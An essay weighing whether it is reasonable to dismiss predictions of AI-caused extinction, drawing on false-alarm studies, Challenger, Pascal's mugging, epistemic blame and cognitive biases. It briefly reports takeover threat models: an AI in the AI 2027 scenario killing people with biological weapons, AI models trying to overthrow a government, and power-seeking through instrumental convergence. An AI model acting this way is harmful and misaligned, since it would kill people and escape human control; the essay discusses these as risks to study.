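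Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should infer. One view is that being alive gives them no evidence about which kind of planet they are on, because they could only ever have found themselves alive. In *Universes* (1989), John Leslie responds with the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other result, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, if the survivors considered both kinds of planet equally likely at the start, they should now think it about 150 times as likely that they are on a safer planet as on a more dangerous one. On either view, simply counting past disasters is biased. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have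 left nobody to count them.

Suppose we accept Leslie's answer and count survival fully as evidence. After 100 failed predictions and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is more than twice the 0.38% chance that the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI. So "they have always been wrong" is a reason for a low p(doom), but not for one low enough to ignore.

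People who dismiss doomsday claims as a class could object that Laplace's rule gives doom too high a probability, because it starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They could also say that people have made far more than 100 such predictions. To get down to 0.1% by counting alone, they would need 998 failed predictions. That many would have to include those of sects that worked out the date of the Last Judgment from scripture, and it is hard to see how their mistakes bear on a forecast by people who build the technology in question.

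### What happened to smaller warnings

Nobody can test the rule on extinctions, so we have to test it on warnings that could come true and leave people alive to see it. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made the best-known attempt in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that governments overreacted to a nonexistent danger, and checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was at least "high confidence" that the feared danger did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

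Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all the cases, which divide up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence did not settle the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
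| Removing the danger would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The feared swine flu epidemic of 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

Their definition suits a study of regulation, but it leaves out some false alarms that matter for estimating how often warnings are wrong. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, yet the case is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated cases were false alarms, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real dangers, so false alarms would make up 35% of the total. If every unsettled case also turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 63%.

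Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Some of the 28 may therefore belong in another row. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently.

How the 88 cases were found matters more for the doomsday rule. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, who were collecting examples of needless fear. We would expect such a sample to be full of false alarms, so it is striking that so many of the dangers were real, and anyone who borrows a list of scares from such a book should check it. But we can't use the 88 cases to estimate what share of all warnings are false, because the critics had no reason to include dangers that everybody accepts, and regulators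 had already ignored most warnings from cranks. To estimate that share, someone would have to list every warning from some period and check a random sample.

None of the 88 cases was a forecast of mass starvation, exhausted resources or extinction. Forecasts about population and resources mostly failed, while warnings about a particular chemical, product or pollutant often proved right. Warnings about AI could be placed in either group, because worried researchers predict an outcome as sweeping as Ehrlich's, but many of them are specialists warning about the technology they work on.

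A warning can also be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as anyone knew a new strain had always caused a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million Americans received one. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. But the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a vaccine that prevented a loss of that size would have been worth its price at any risk above 3.5%. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic looked more likely, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

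### A warning that managers overruled

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show the opposite mistake. Price helped run two Cambridge centres that study the risks of technology. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the shuttle's boosters, had warned managers in writing that the rubber seals could fail and cause a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours for a delay. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers gave in and approved the launch, and all seven crew members died.

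All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had returned safely, and NASA's managers put the risk of a disastrous failure at about 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of failure on the next flight after 24 successes. NASA lost two crews in the 135 flights made before the shuttle retired in 2011, a rate of about 1 in 68. Laplace's rule overestimated that rate by a factor of less than three, while the managers underestimated it by a factor of almost 1,500.

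Price chose Challenger because the disaster happened, just as Pinker chose Iraq because the weapons weren't there. Engineers must have asked for many delays that would have proved unnecessary, and nobody writes about those, so Challenger doesn't show that warnings are usually right. But NASA had similar cases and immediate feedback, and people there still took a run of successes as proof of safety. People judging AI risk have neither, so they are more likely to make that mistake.

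### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a court. Doctors admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending a heart attack home could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

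Acting is better than not acting if the probability of a true case is above C/(C + L), where C is the harm of a false alarm and L is the harm of missing a true case. If missing a heart attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, doctors should admit anyone with a risk above about 0.1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. Each threshold is reasonable for its own institution but would be wrong for the other.

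The threshold for AI likewise depends on who is deciding and what they can do. The sceptics in Karger's project at first put the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people at 0.1%, which amounts to 8 million deaths on average. Someone who could remove a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average, which is worth more than almost anything else a person could do. A civil servant with a one in a million chance of bringing about that reduction would save 0.8 of a life on average, still well worth some weeks of work. A reader whose attention changes nothing would save nobody, and it would make no difference to anyone if his estimate of the risk were wrong by a factor of 100.

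The last case is an approximation, since most people have some influence through voting, choosing careers and talking to others. But the point roughly holds, and it explains why the same shortcut can be harmless in a retired dentist and negligent in a minister for technology.

### Pascal's mugging

If enormous stakes can make up for a tiny probability, anyone can justify any demand by claiming large enough stakes. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a dialogue by Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an immense reward. Suppose a stranger says that $10 will stop a device that is about to kill everyone on Earth, and we think there is a 1 in 10 billion chance that he is telling the truth. With eight billion people alive, paying him would save 0.8 lives in expectation, which is a very good use of $10. If we lower the probability,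 he can raise the stakes by counting the thousands of generations who would never be born.

The danger goes beyond losing money. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that a dogmatic longtermist, someone who puts the far future above everything else, would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. The class-dismissal rule is a reasonable defence against such people, because those who follow it never start the calculation and so can't be persuaded by a bigger number.

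Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical reply has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He also thinks that it doesn't apply to AI, where "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". This second point is weak on its own, because the mugger could just as easily claim a 50% chance, and a claimed probability deserves no more trust than the person claiming it. Freitas-Groff makes the point better when he says that people worried about AI used to rely on vast stakes to justify concern about a tiny risk, and later argued that the risk was not that small.

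The best evidence that AI risk is not a Pascal's mugging comes from forecasters who aren't worried about it. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. These forecasters had no wish to frighten anyone, and they had spent months hearing the arguments. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can still call the worry a mugging, but needs a reason for being so much more confident than the sceptics who studied the question.

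Price's slogan sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, but he doesn't spell out that drastic measures need a higher one. In the formula, C is small if acting means paying for a few researchers and enormous if it means halting a technology or going to war. A 0.1% risk can easily justify the first but may not justify the second, as in the earlier comparison of a testing scheme with a long pause. Price calls the dismissive tone of a 2023 Nature editorial little short of reckless. That is a fair criticism of a journal that told readers to stop discussing the subject, but it would be unfair to an editor who had examined the risk and opposed a pause.

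### Who may use the rule

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a security guard who hears noises at night and always decides that it's the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, and his employer could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Rock is Strong*, grants that such a rock is useful to anyone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. It doesn't help the guard's employer, who wanted to know when there was a robber.

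People whose job is to spot exceptions can't dismiss doomsday claims as a class at work. They include regulators, safety staff at AI companies, ministers and their expert advisers. If a safety researcher says she hasn't looked into loss of control because doomsayers are always wrong, it's fair to call her careless even if no disaster ever happens. The charge is unfair if she looked into it and disagreed. LeCun, for instance, may compare AI fears to older ones, but he also gives reasons for expecting people to keep control.

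Institutions can come to follow the rule without anyone choosing it. In another of Alexander's stories, a queen asks her advisers about a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some study the lava, and others secretly consult a rock marked "the volcano is not erupting". Over a thirty-year reign, the second group has a 97% chance of never being wrong. The queen punishes those who raise false alarms and promotes those who don't, until nobody at court is studying the volcano. Governments that judge their advisers on AI by whether last year's warnings came true would also end up with advisers who don't study the danger.

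People also go wrong when they count each expert who dismisses doomsday claims as a class as independent evidence. A reader who thinks a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance might hear several experts dismiss it and lower her estimate to 1 in 100,000. If the experts all relied on a record of failed predictions that she had already considered, she should have stayed at 1 in 1,000. Worried people make the same mistake when they hear one argument from ten friends and count it ten times.

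Someone with no special knowledge and very little influence can reasonably use the rule to decide which warnings to spend an evening on. It suits a leaflet, a video or a stranger's calculation from scripture, where nothing distinguishes the claim from thousands of others. But the rule doesn't give them a probability of doom, so if asked for one, they should say that they haven't looked into it, or start from something like Laplace's 1%. They also have no grounds for calling people who did look into it irrational.

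People who dismiss doomsday claims as a class should also drop that rule when a warning differs from the others in an important way. People do something similar when they judge a city's size by whether they recognize its name, but ignore recognition for Chernobyl because it is famous for another reason. The clearest sign of a difference is that many specialists in the technology share the worry and were not recruited because of it. Most of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or more, and no comparable share of seismologists thinks an earthquake is that likely to end the world.

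## Judging people who decline to examine the arguments

Critics blame people who say "I haven't looked into it," even though these people have made no claim about AI that a critic could refute. Philosophers call this epistemic blame, meaning criticism of a person for how they formed, kept or avoided a belief. Whether it is fair depends a good deal on why the person hasn't looked.

### Four reasons for not looking

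Some people, including some AI experts, have never heard the arguments. Many of the experts Field surveyed knew little about instrumental convergence. Others know the arguments exist but spend their time on other things. A nurse with two jobs and a sick father has little time to study AI risk, and she probably hasn't studied pension reform either. Someone else may have heard an argument and found nothing wrong with it, but still not changed his mind, as most people do with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. And some people avoid an argument because they suspect that it is sound and that accepting it would mean giving something up.

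People who have never heard the arguments, people who are too busy to study them, and people who are avoiding them may all say "I don't worry about that", so a critic has to ask more. Asking what they think the worried people are claiming will usually identify the first group. It is harder to tell the busy from the evasive, but if someone has read six books on climate change and won't open one on AI, lack of time isn't the only reason.

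### The case for blame

William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) makes the classic case for judging people by how they reach their beliefs. A shipowner doubts that an old ship is seaworthy, but he reassures himself that it has come home safely from many voyages and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he reached that belief by stifling his doubts instead of inspecting the ship.

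Clifford also condemns anyone who "purposely avoids the reading of books" that call their beliefs into question. He imagines a man who says he is too busy to study the arguments, and answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." By that standard, the nurse may ignore AI risk, but she may not also believe that it is nonsense or that we are all doomed.

Clifford's rule is too strict, since everyone believes many things on other people's word. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave a narrower reason for blame in *Should Have Known* (2017). A doctor who has read no medical journals for ten years might prescribe a drug that recent trials have shown to be dangerous. Even if all the evidence she has supports the prescription, she is at fault, because her patients are entitled to expect her to keep up with the research. On Goldberg's view, evidence that a person should have had can count against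 her belief even though she doesn't have it.

The duty to examine the arguments comes from a person's role and from what others may reasonably expect of someone in it. Goldberg's argument is harder to apply to AI than to medicine, though, because there are long-settled expectations about what doctors read, but none about what a minister should know about loss of control over AI.

### Why nobody can look into everything

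In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), the philosopher Jane Friedman imagines standing in Manhattan and counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count them correctly, she has to ignore the people, cars and conversations around her, although she could easily learn a lot about them. Looking into one question properly means neglecting others. Her principle is that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the steps necessary to answer it. This principle covers how to pursue a question we have taken up, but not which questions to take up. A critic who blames the nurse therefore has to give a moral or practical reason why she should have looked into AI.

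One such reason is that examining the arguments could change what she does. Take the long pause from the earlier example, which breaks even at a 2% risk of extinction. A decision maker who thinks the risk is 1% won't pause. Suppose studying the arguments has a one in ten chance of raising her estimate to 5%, and would otherwise lower it to about 0.6%. On the same figures, the pause is worth $45 trillion at a 5% risk, so the study is worth a tenth of that on average, or $4.5 trillion.

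An official with one chance in a million of swinging the decision would still do $4.5 million worth of good by studying the arguments. If a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the election has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the policy, her study would be worth $45 to the country and would take several evenings. These figures are invented, but the gap between the official and the voter would remain under most changes to them.

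### Arguments a person can't answer

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander defended people who refuse to be persuaded by arguments. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the critics and found them obviously right, until their critics' replies convinced him again. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones on ancient history, so being convinced by one meant very little, and he went back to believing the historians. He thinks most people are wise to treat most arguments this way. He added that the smartest people he knew had no good answer to the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and carried on as though it were false.

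This is a good defence of the man who hears the case for AI doom, can't fault it and stays calm, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk entirely. When an argument for doom persuades the woman who falls for one bad argument in ten, the chance that it is correct goes from 0.1% to 0.9%. She should still think it is probably wrong, but she should take it more seriously than before. Alexander also had a consensus of historians to fall back on. Someone who defers to AI researchers instead of judging AI risk himself doesn't arrive at a risk of zero, because their median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10%.

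Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), arguing that a person who knows a conclusion is false may refuse to be moved by an argument for it, even if she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find the flaw. For example, we know that things move, so we may reject a proof that they don't before finding its flaw. An unworried person could use this defence only if she knew that AI won't kill everyone. The median superforecaster's answer implies a 99.62% credence that humanity will survive AI, which is not a claim to know it. People who say they are certain of doom can't easily use the defence either.

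A paradox due to the philosopher Saul Kripke shows the problem with relying too heavily on such knowledge. Suppose I know that AI won't kill everyone. Then any evidence that it will is misleading, because it points to something false. I don't want to be misled, so I should resolve now to ignore any such evidence. This conclusion is absurd, because the same argument would let people be dogmatic about anything they know. Gilbert Harman, who discussed the paradox in *Thought* (1973), answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge. If I am 99.9% sure that we will survive, and then see something 50 times as likely if we are doomed as if we aren't, my confidence should fall to about 95%. I then no longer know that the evidence is misleading, so my resolution to ignore it is no longer justified.

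### What Gowers avoided

Before the mathematician Timothy Gowers set out to think through the question of AI risk, part of him had been "actively resisting" it, he wrote, because he feared having to face moral responsibilities that he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He recalled avoiding Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way. After hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, he left it unread and carried on eating meat, slightly uncomfortably. He later cut down because of climate change.

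When people avoid an argument because they think it would persuade them, the more convincing they expect it to be, the more reason they have to avoid it. If they skip a book for this reason, the fact that they remain unpersuaded is no evidence about the book's quality. This kind of avoidance therefore undermines a person's opinion more than lack of time does.

Declining to examine the arguments isn't always blameworthy, however. Someone recovering from severe depression may have an excellent reason to avoid books about extinction. She shouldn't reassure other people that there is nothing to fear, since she hasn't looked, but it would be cruel to fault her for not looking. Gowers stayed away partly out of fear and partly because climate change already took up most of the attention he gave to disasters.

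Gowers changed course when he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced on receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, had invited him. When Gowers accepted, he decided it was time to think harder about the risk from AI. Goldberg would say that, because of this role, other people could now expect him to do so.

Gowers also describes a useful way to tell how far someone has looked into a dispute, which is to sort its arguments into layers. The first layer consists of the arguments that occur to people straight away, the second of the usual replies, the third of the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when a climate denier uses a first-layer argument whose answer anyone can find in two seconds. He admits that until recently his own arguments against AI risk were mostly first-layer ones. In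 January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in which his main point was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was because he had said little that interested Yudkowsky.

The usual reply to his point is that a chess program beats people without wanting anything in the way a person does, and an AI could pursue a goal in the same sense. A sceptic can answer that chess programs pursue only chess, and nobody has shown that a general system would pursue anything so single-mindedly. People who worry about AI also have arguments that come to mind straight away, such as "more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones." The reply is that people share the planet with millions of less intelligent species and have left most of them alone.

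Gowers asks only that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons realise that those reasons have been answered and that they need to rebut the answers. A person who hasn't got past the first layer has hardly examined the arguments. But reaching a higher layer doesn't make anyone right, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests that each new layer may convince a reader as thoroughly as the last.

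### What Pinker declined

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. He wrote that Pinker had done enough calling worried people "paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport: they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward put-downs, and have results that depend on who buys a ticket. He agreed that bets are useful for finding the truth, but thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on how an audience will vote. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander warmly. He still held that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

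Pinker then explained why he doubts the scenarios. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site that summarised his letter, he also thinks that stories like the paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that nobody has properly constrained, and he wants to address them through careful safety engineering,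 independent oversight and human control.

In his reply, Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage. He had earlier accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventional lives.

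He answered that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, even though the word is hard to define, and that if each generation keeps improving, a later one will surpass us. Nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a man, even though people can argue about whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, fat one. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests. He also pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2022, and again in 2023, that progress would continue, and had been wrong.

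Alexander makes the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Pinker's failed predictions count against his expectation that progress will stall, and he has conceded some of that. But those predictions concern how capable AI becomes, and much of Pinker's case is about what a capable system would do. The cruise ship doesn't address that, or his point that even a very clever system has to run experiments to find things out.

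Pinker (2026) replied again in November, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and adds drily that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Its authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people, and their median dates were later. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban, and that they quarrel only about what kind of thing it is.

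The podcast host Shapira devoted a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to the question "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" Pinker owes his readers a defence of what he tells them, and he has offered one in writing. Aaronson (2022) mentions in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker had earlier defended his views by email, in exchanges about whether language models would keep improving. Refusing a format is different from refusing to examine an argument, particularly when the challenger agrees that the format is bad for finding the truth.

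Live questioning still has an advantage over essays, because an essay writer chooses which objections to answer, while an opponent who is present can keep asking about the one he left out. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI could seek power because power helps with almost any goal, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. If the complaint is right, the gap is serious, because instrumental convergence is the standard reply to his point about dominance. A critic who wants to blame Pinker should check whether he answers that reply in his two long pieces, which is a better test than whether he appeared on stage.

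In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, excerpted on the page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander sensibly told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was irrelevant. He described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for others to evaluate.

### Four questions for a critic

A critic deciding whether to blame someone for not looking can ask four questions:

- Does the person speak publicly about the subject or make decisions for others?
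- How cheap is a first look?
- Are credible people raising the matter?
- Does the person have a motive for avoiding it that is independent of the truth?

The question about speaking and deciding matters most, both for Goldberg's reason and because of the $45 and $4.5 trillion figures. A first look now takes nearly everyone only an evening or two, since it need only get them past Gowers's first layer.

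Credible people are raising concerns about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president because they could see how fast AI was developing. Terence Tao supported the letter but didn't sign it because people who had worked with the AI industry were excluded. Mathematicians have no special knowledge of extinction, but they can judge how fast AI is improving at mathematics. Other credible people, including Pinker and the superforecasters, think the danger is exaggerated. If credible support is a reason to examine an argument, worried people should examine the other side's arguments too.

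The answer about motive tells a critic how far to trust the person's opinion, and only sometimes whether to blame them.

### The citizen and the columnist

A private citizen who gives up on the arguments about AI risk, or never looks at them, has done nothing wrong, because she decides only for herself. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how hard it is for an average person to follow a dispute in which some smart people take the danger seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. Even if she stays away out of fear, a friend could fairly ask her only to stop telling people the danger is all hype. It would still be reasonable to suggest an evening's reading, since she votes and may have children choosing careers.

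Readers assume that a columnist who writes about AI has examined the arguments, so it is fair to criticize one who calls the warnings marketing without checking the obvious counter-evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that respondents to the AI Impacts survey are mostly academics with no company affiliation, that 72% of them wanted more priority for safety research, and that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. A columnist who makes the marketing claim should have an answer to this evidence. It is less fair to criticize a commentator for silence, which is not a failure of inquiry. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recounts one such complaint, from a listener who told a technology podcast's co-host that he had failed to speak up for ordinary people who are terrified of AI.

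Columnists who repeat the warnings have the same duty to examine the arguments as those who dismiss them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists devoted endless space to Coxon and Hubinger and hardly any to where their claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow". The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in the article, says that the press ignores critics of the industry or puts them in the "sceptics box". A columnist who prints the 10% figure without ever asking Hubinger's critics why they reject it has looked into the matter no further than one who calls it marketing.

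### The minister

A minister for technology has the strongest duty of the four. She can ask officials to do the reading, but she has to make sure that somebody does it and reports what they find. Paul Christiano, who ran safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also sees a risk that AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year.

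She may decide that he is wrong. But when someone with his record warns governments about a danger to them, she is at fault if her department has never examined his reasons, whether or not the harm occurs. Being unable to judge the arguments herself doesn't excuse her, because it is her job to appoint people who can, including some who disagree with him.

She also has motives for not asking. A finding that the risk is high would upset companies she wants to attract and colleagues who are counting on growth. If her government had promised a crackdown, a finding that the risk is low would be awkward instead. In either case, we should be suspicious of a minister who commissions advice only from people whose answer she already knows.

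### The worried researcher who ignores the sceptics

Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian report based on a *New York Times* article, describes the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which Christiano leads. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to work there. He knows that his fears sound like science fiction outside Berkeley and that professional forecasters put the risk of extinction below 1%. Some outsiders call the Berkeley community an echo chamber whose members live in the same houses, work in the same building and share the same predictions. Some people in the wider safety movement have put off having children or stopped saving for retirement.

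Suppose one of Winer's colleagues, unlike him, has never considered why the forecasters say less than 1%. She speaks about the risk in public and her advice may reach ministers, so people are entitled to expect that she has. A first look would take her an evening. She also has as strong a motive to avoid the question as Gowers had. If the sceptics are right, she gave up a career, and perhaps children, for a danger that was never likely. People see that kind of motive more easily in an executive with shares than in someone who has made sacrifices.

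She can ration her attention like anyone else. If she worked through the usual objections years ago, she needn't read every new article that repeats them. But she should know the strongest objections from outside her own circle. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution posted, Pinker complained that discussions of AI extinction were cut off from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and the history of technology. She could test whether she knows such objections by writing down his argument about observation and experiment in terms he would accept, and then her answer to it. If she can't do either, she is where Gowers was in January 2025, with first-layer arguments, though hers are for the other side.

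## Explaining a reaction to AI risk by a cognitive bias

People who think someone is wrong about AI often blame a cognitive bias, an error that many people make in the same direction because of how they think. The best-known survey of the biases that might matter here is Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), in which he collected dozens of experiments and asked what they implied about disasters nobody has seen. He was already worried about AI, and he mostly explained why other people were too calm. But he also warned that someone who knows many biases can find one in any argument they dislike.

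### Biases that critics blame for calm

Scope neglect is the tendency for people's concern about a problem to change little with its size. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to put nets over oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people pictured a single exhausted bird covered in oil and chose an amount based on that image. Yudkowsky thinks people respond to human deaths in much the same way, so a risk of 100 million deaths hardly troubles them more than a risk of 10 million.

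Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite warnings. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. When dams stopped the small floods, people took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. Since nobody remembers a human extinction, people may underestimate that risk too.

Other people's calm can also be misleading. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where people were waiting. 75% of those who were alone left to report it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

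### Biases that critics blame for alarm

People who rely on availability judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A later study found that people's errors closely followed what newspapers reported. Yudkowsky complained that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

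Dread is the special fear people have of catastrophes they can't control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the next year.

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is and ignoring how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the median answers were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. A sceptic could say that people worried about AI are treating extinction like the shock, so that a 0.1% chance frightens them almost as much as a 10% chance.

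### One bias, two conclusions

Yudkowsky's chapter uses availability bias to explain both why people worry too little (they can't remember an extinction) and why they worry too much (they can remember *Terminator*). Critics can also use most of the other biases to explain either reaction.

| Bias | As an explanation of calm | As an explanation of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Nobody remembers an extinction | Everyone remembers the films |
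| Conjunction fallacy (finding a detailed story likelier than a simple one) | Detailed plans for keeping AI safe sound convincing | Detailed stories of doom sound convincing |
| Affect heuristic (judging risks and benefits by one overall feeling) | People who like AI think it is safe | People who dislike AI companies think it is dangerous |
| Confirmation bias | Sceptics look for reasons not to worry | Worried people look for reasons to worry |

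Suppose Maria's p(doom) is 20% and her brother's is 0.1%. A critic who knows only about Maria will attribute her estimate to films, and one who knows only about her brother will attribute his to the lack of past extinctions. If the siblings swapped estimates, the critics would swap explanations, so the explanations can't help us decide which sibling is wrong. For that, we would need to know how strongly each influence affected them and what they ought to have concluded without it. But Maria and her brother disagree about what they ought to have concluded.

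When Yudkowsky first thought about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the greatest benefits and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits, but AI worried him more than any other technology. He blames the affect heuristic for his early calm. A sceptic could blame something else for his later worry, but would need to examine his reasons to find out whether that was fair.

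### Reading about a danger and living with it

People also react differently to a rare event depending on how they learned about it. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004) offered students choices such as a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read the odds, while others had to discover them by sampling each option as often as they liked before choosing. Among the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

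One reason is that many of the students who sampled never saw the rare loss. They typically tried each option about seven times, and the chance of missing a 10% event seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A person who has never seen the loss may act as though it were unlikely because her sample is small, not because she is foolish.

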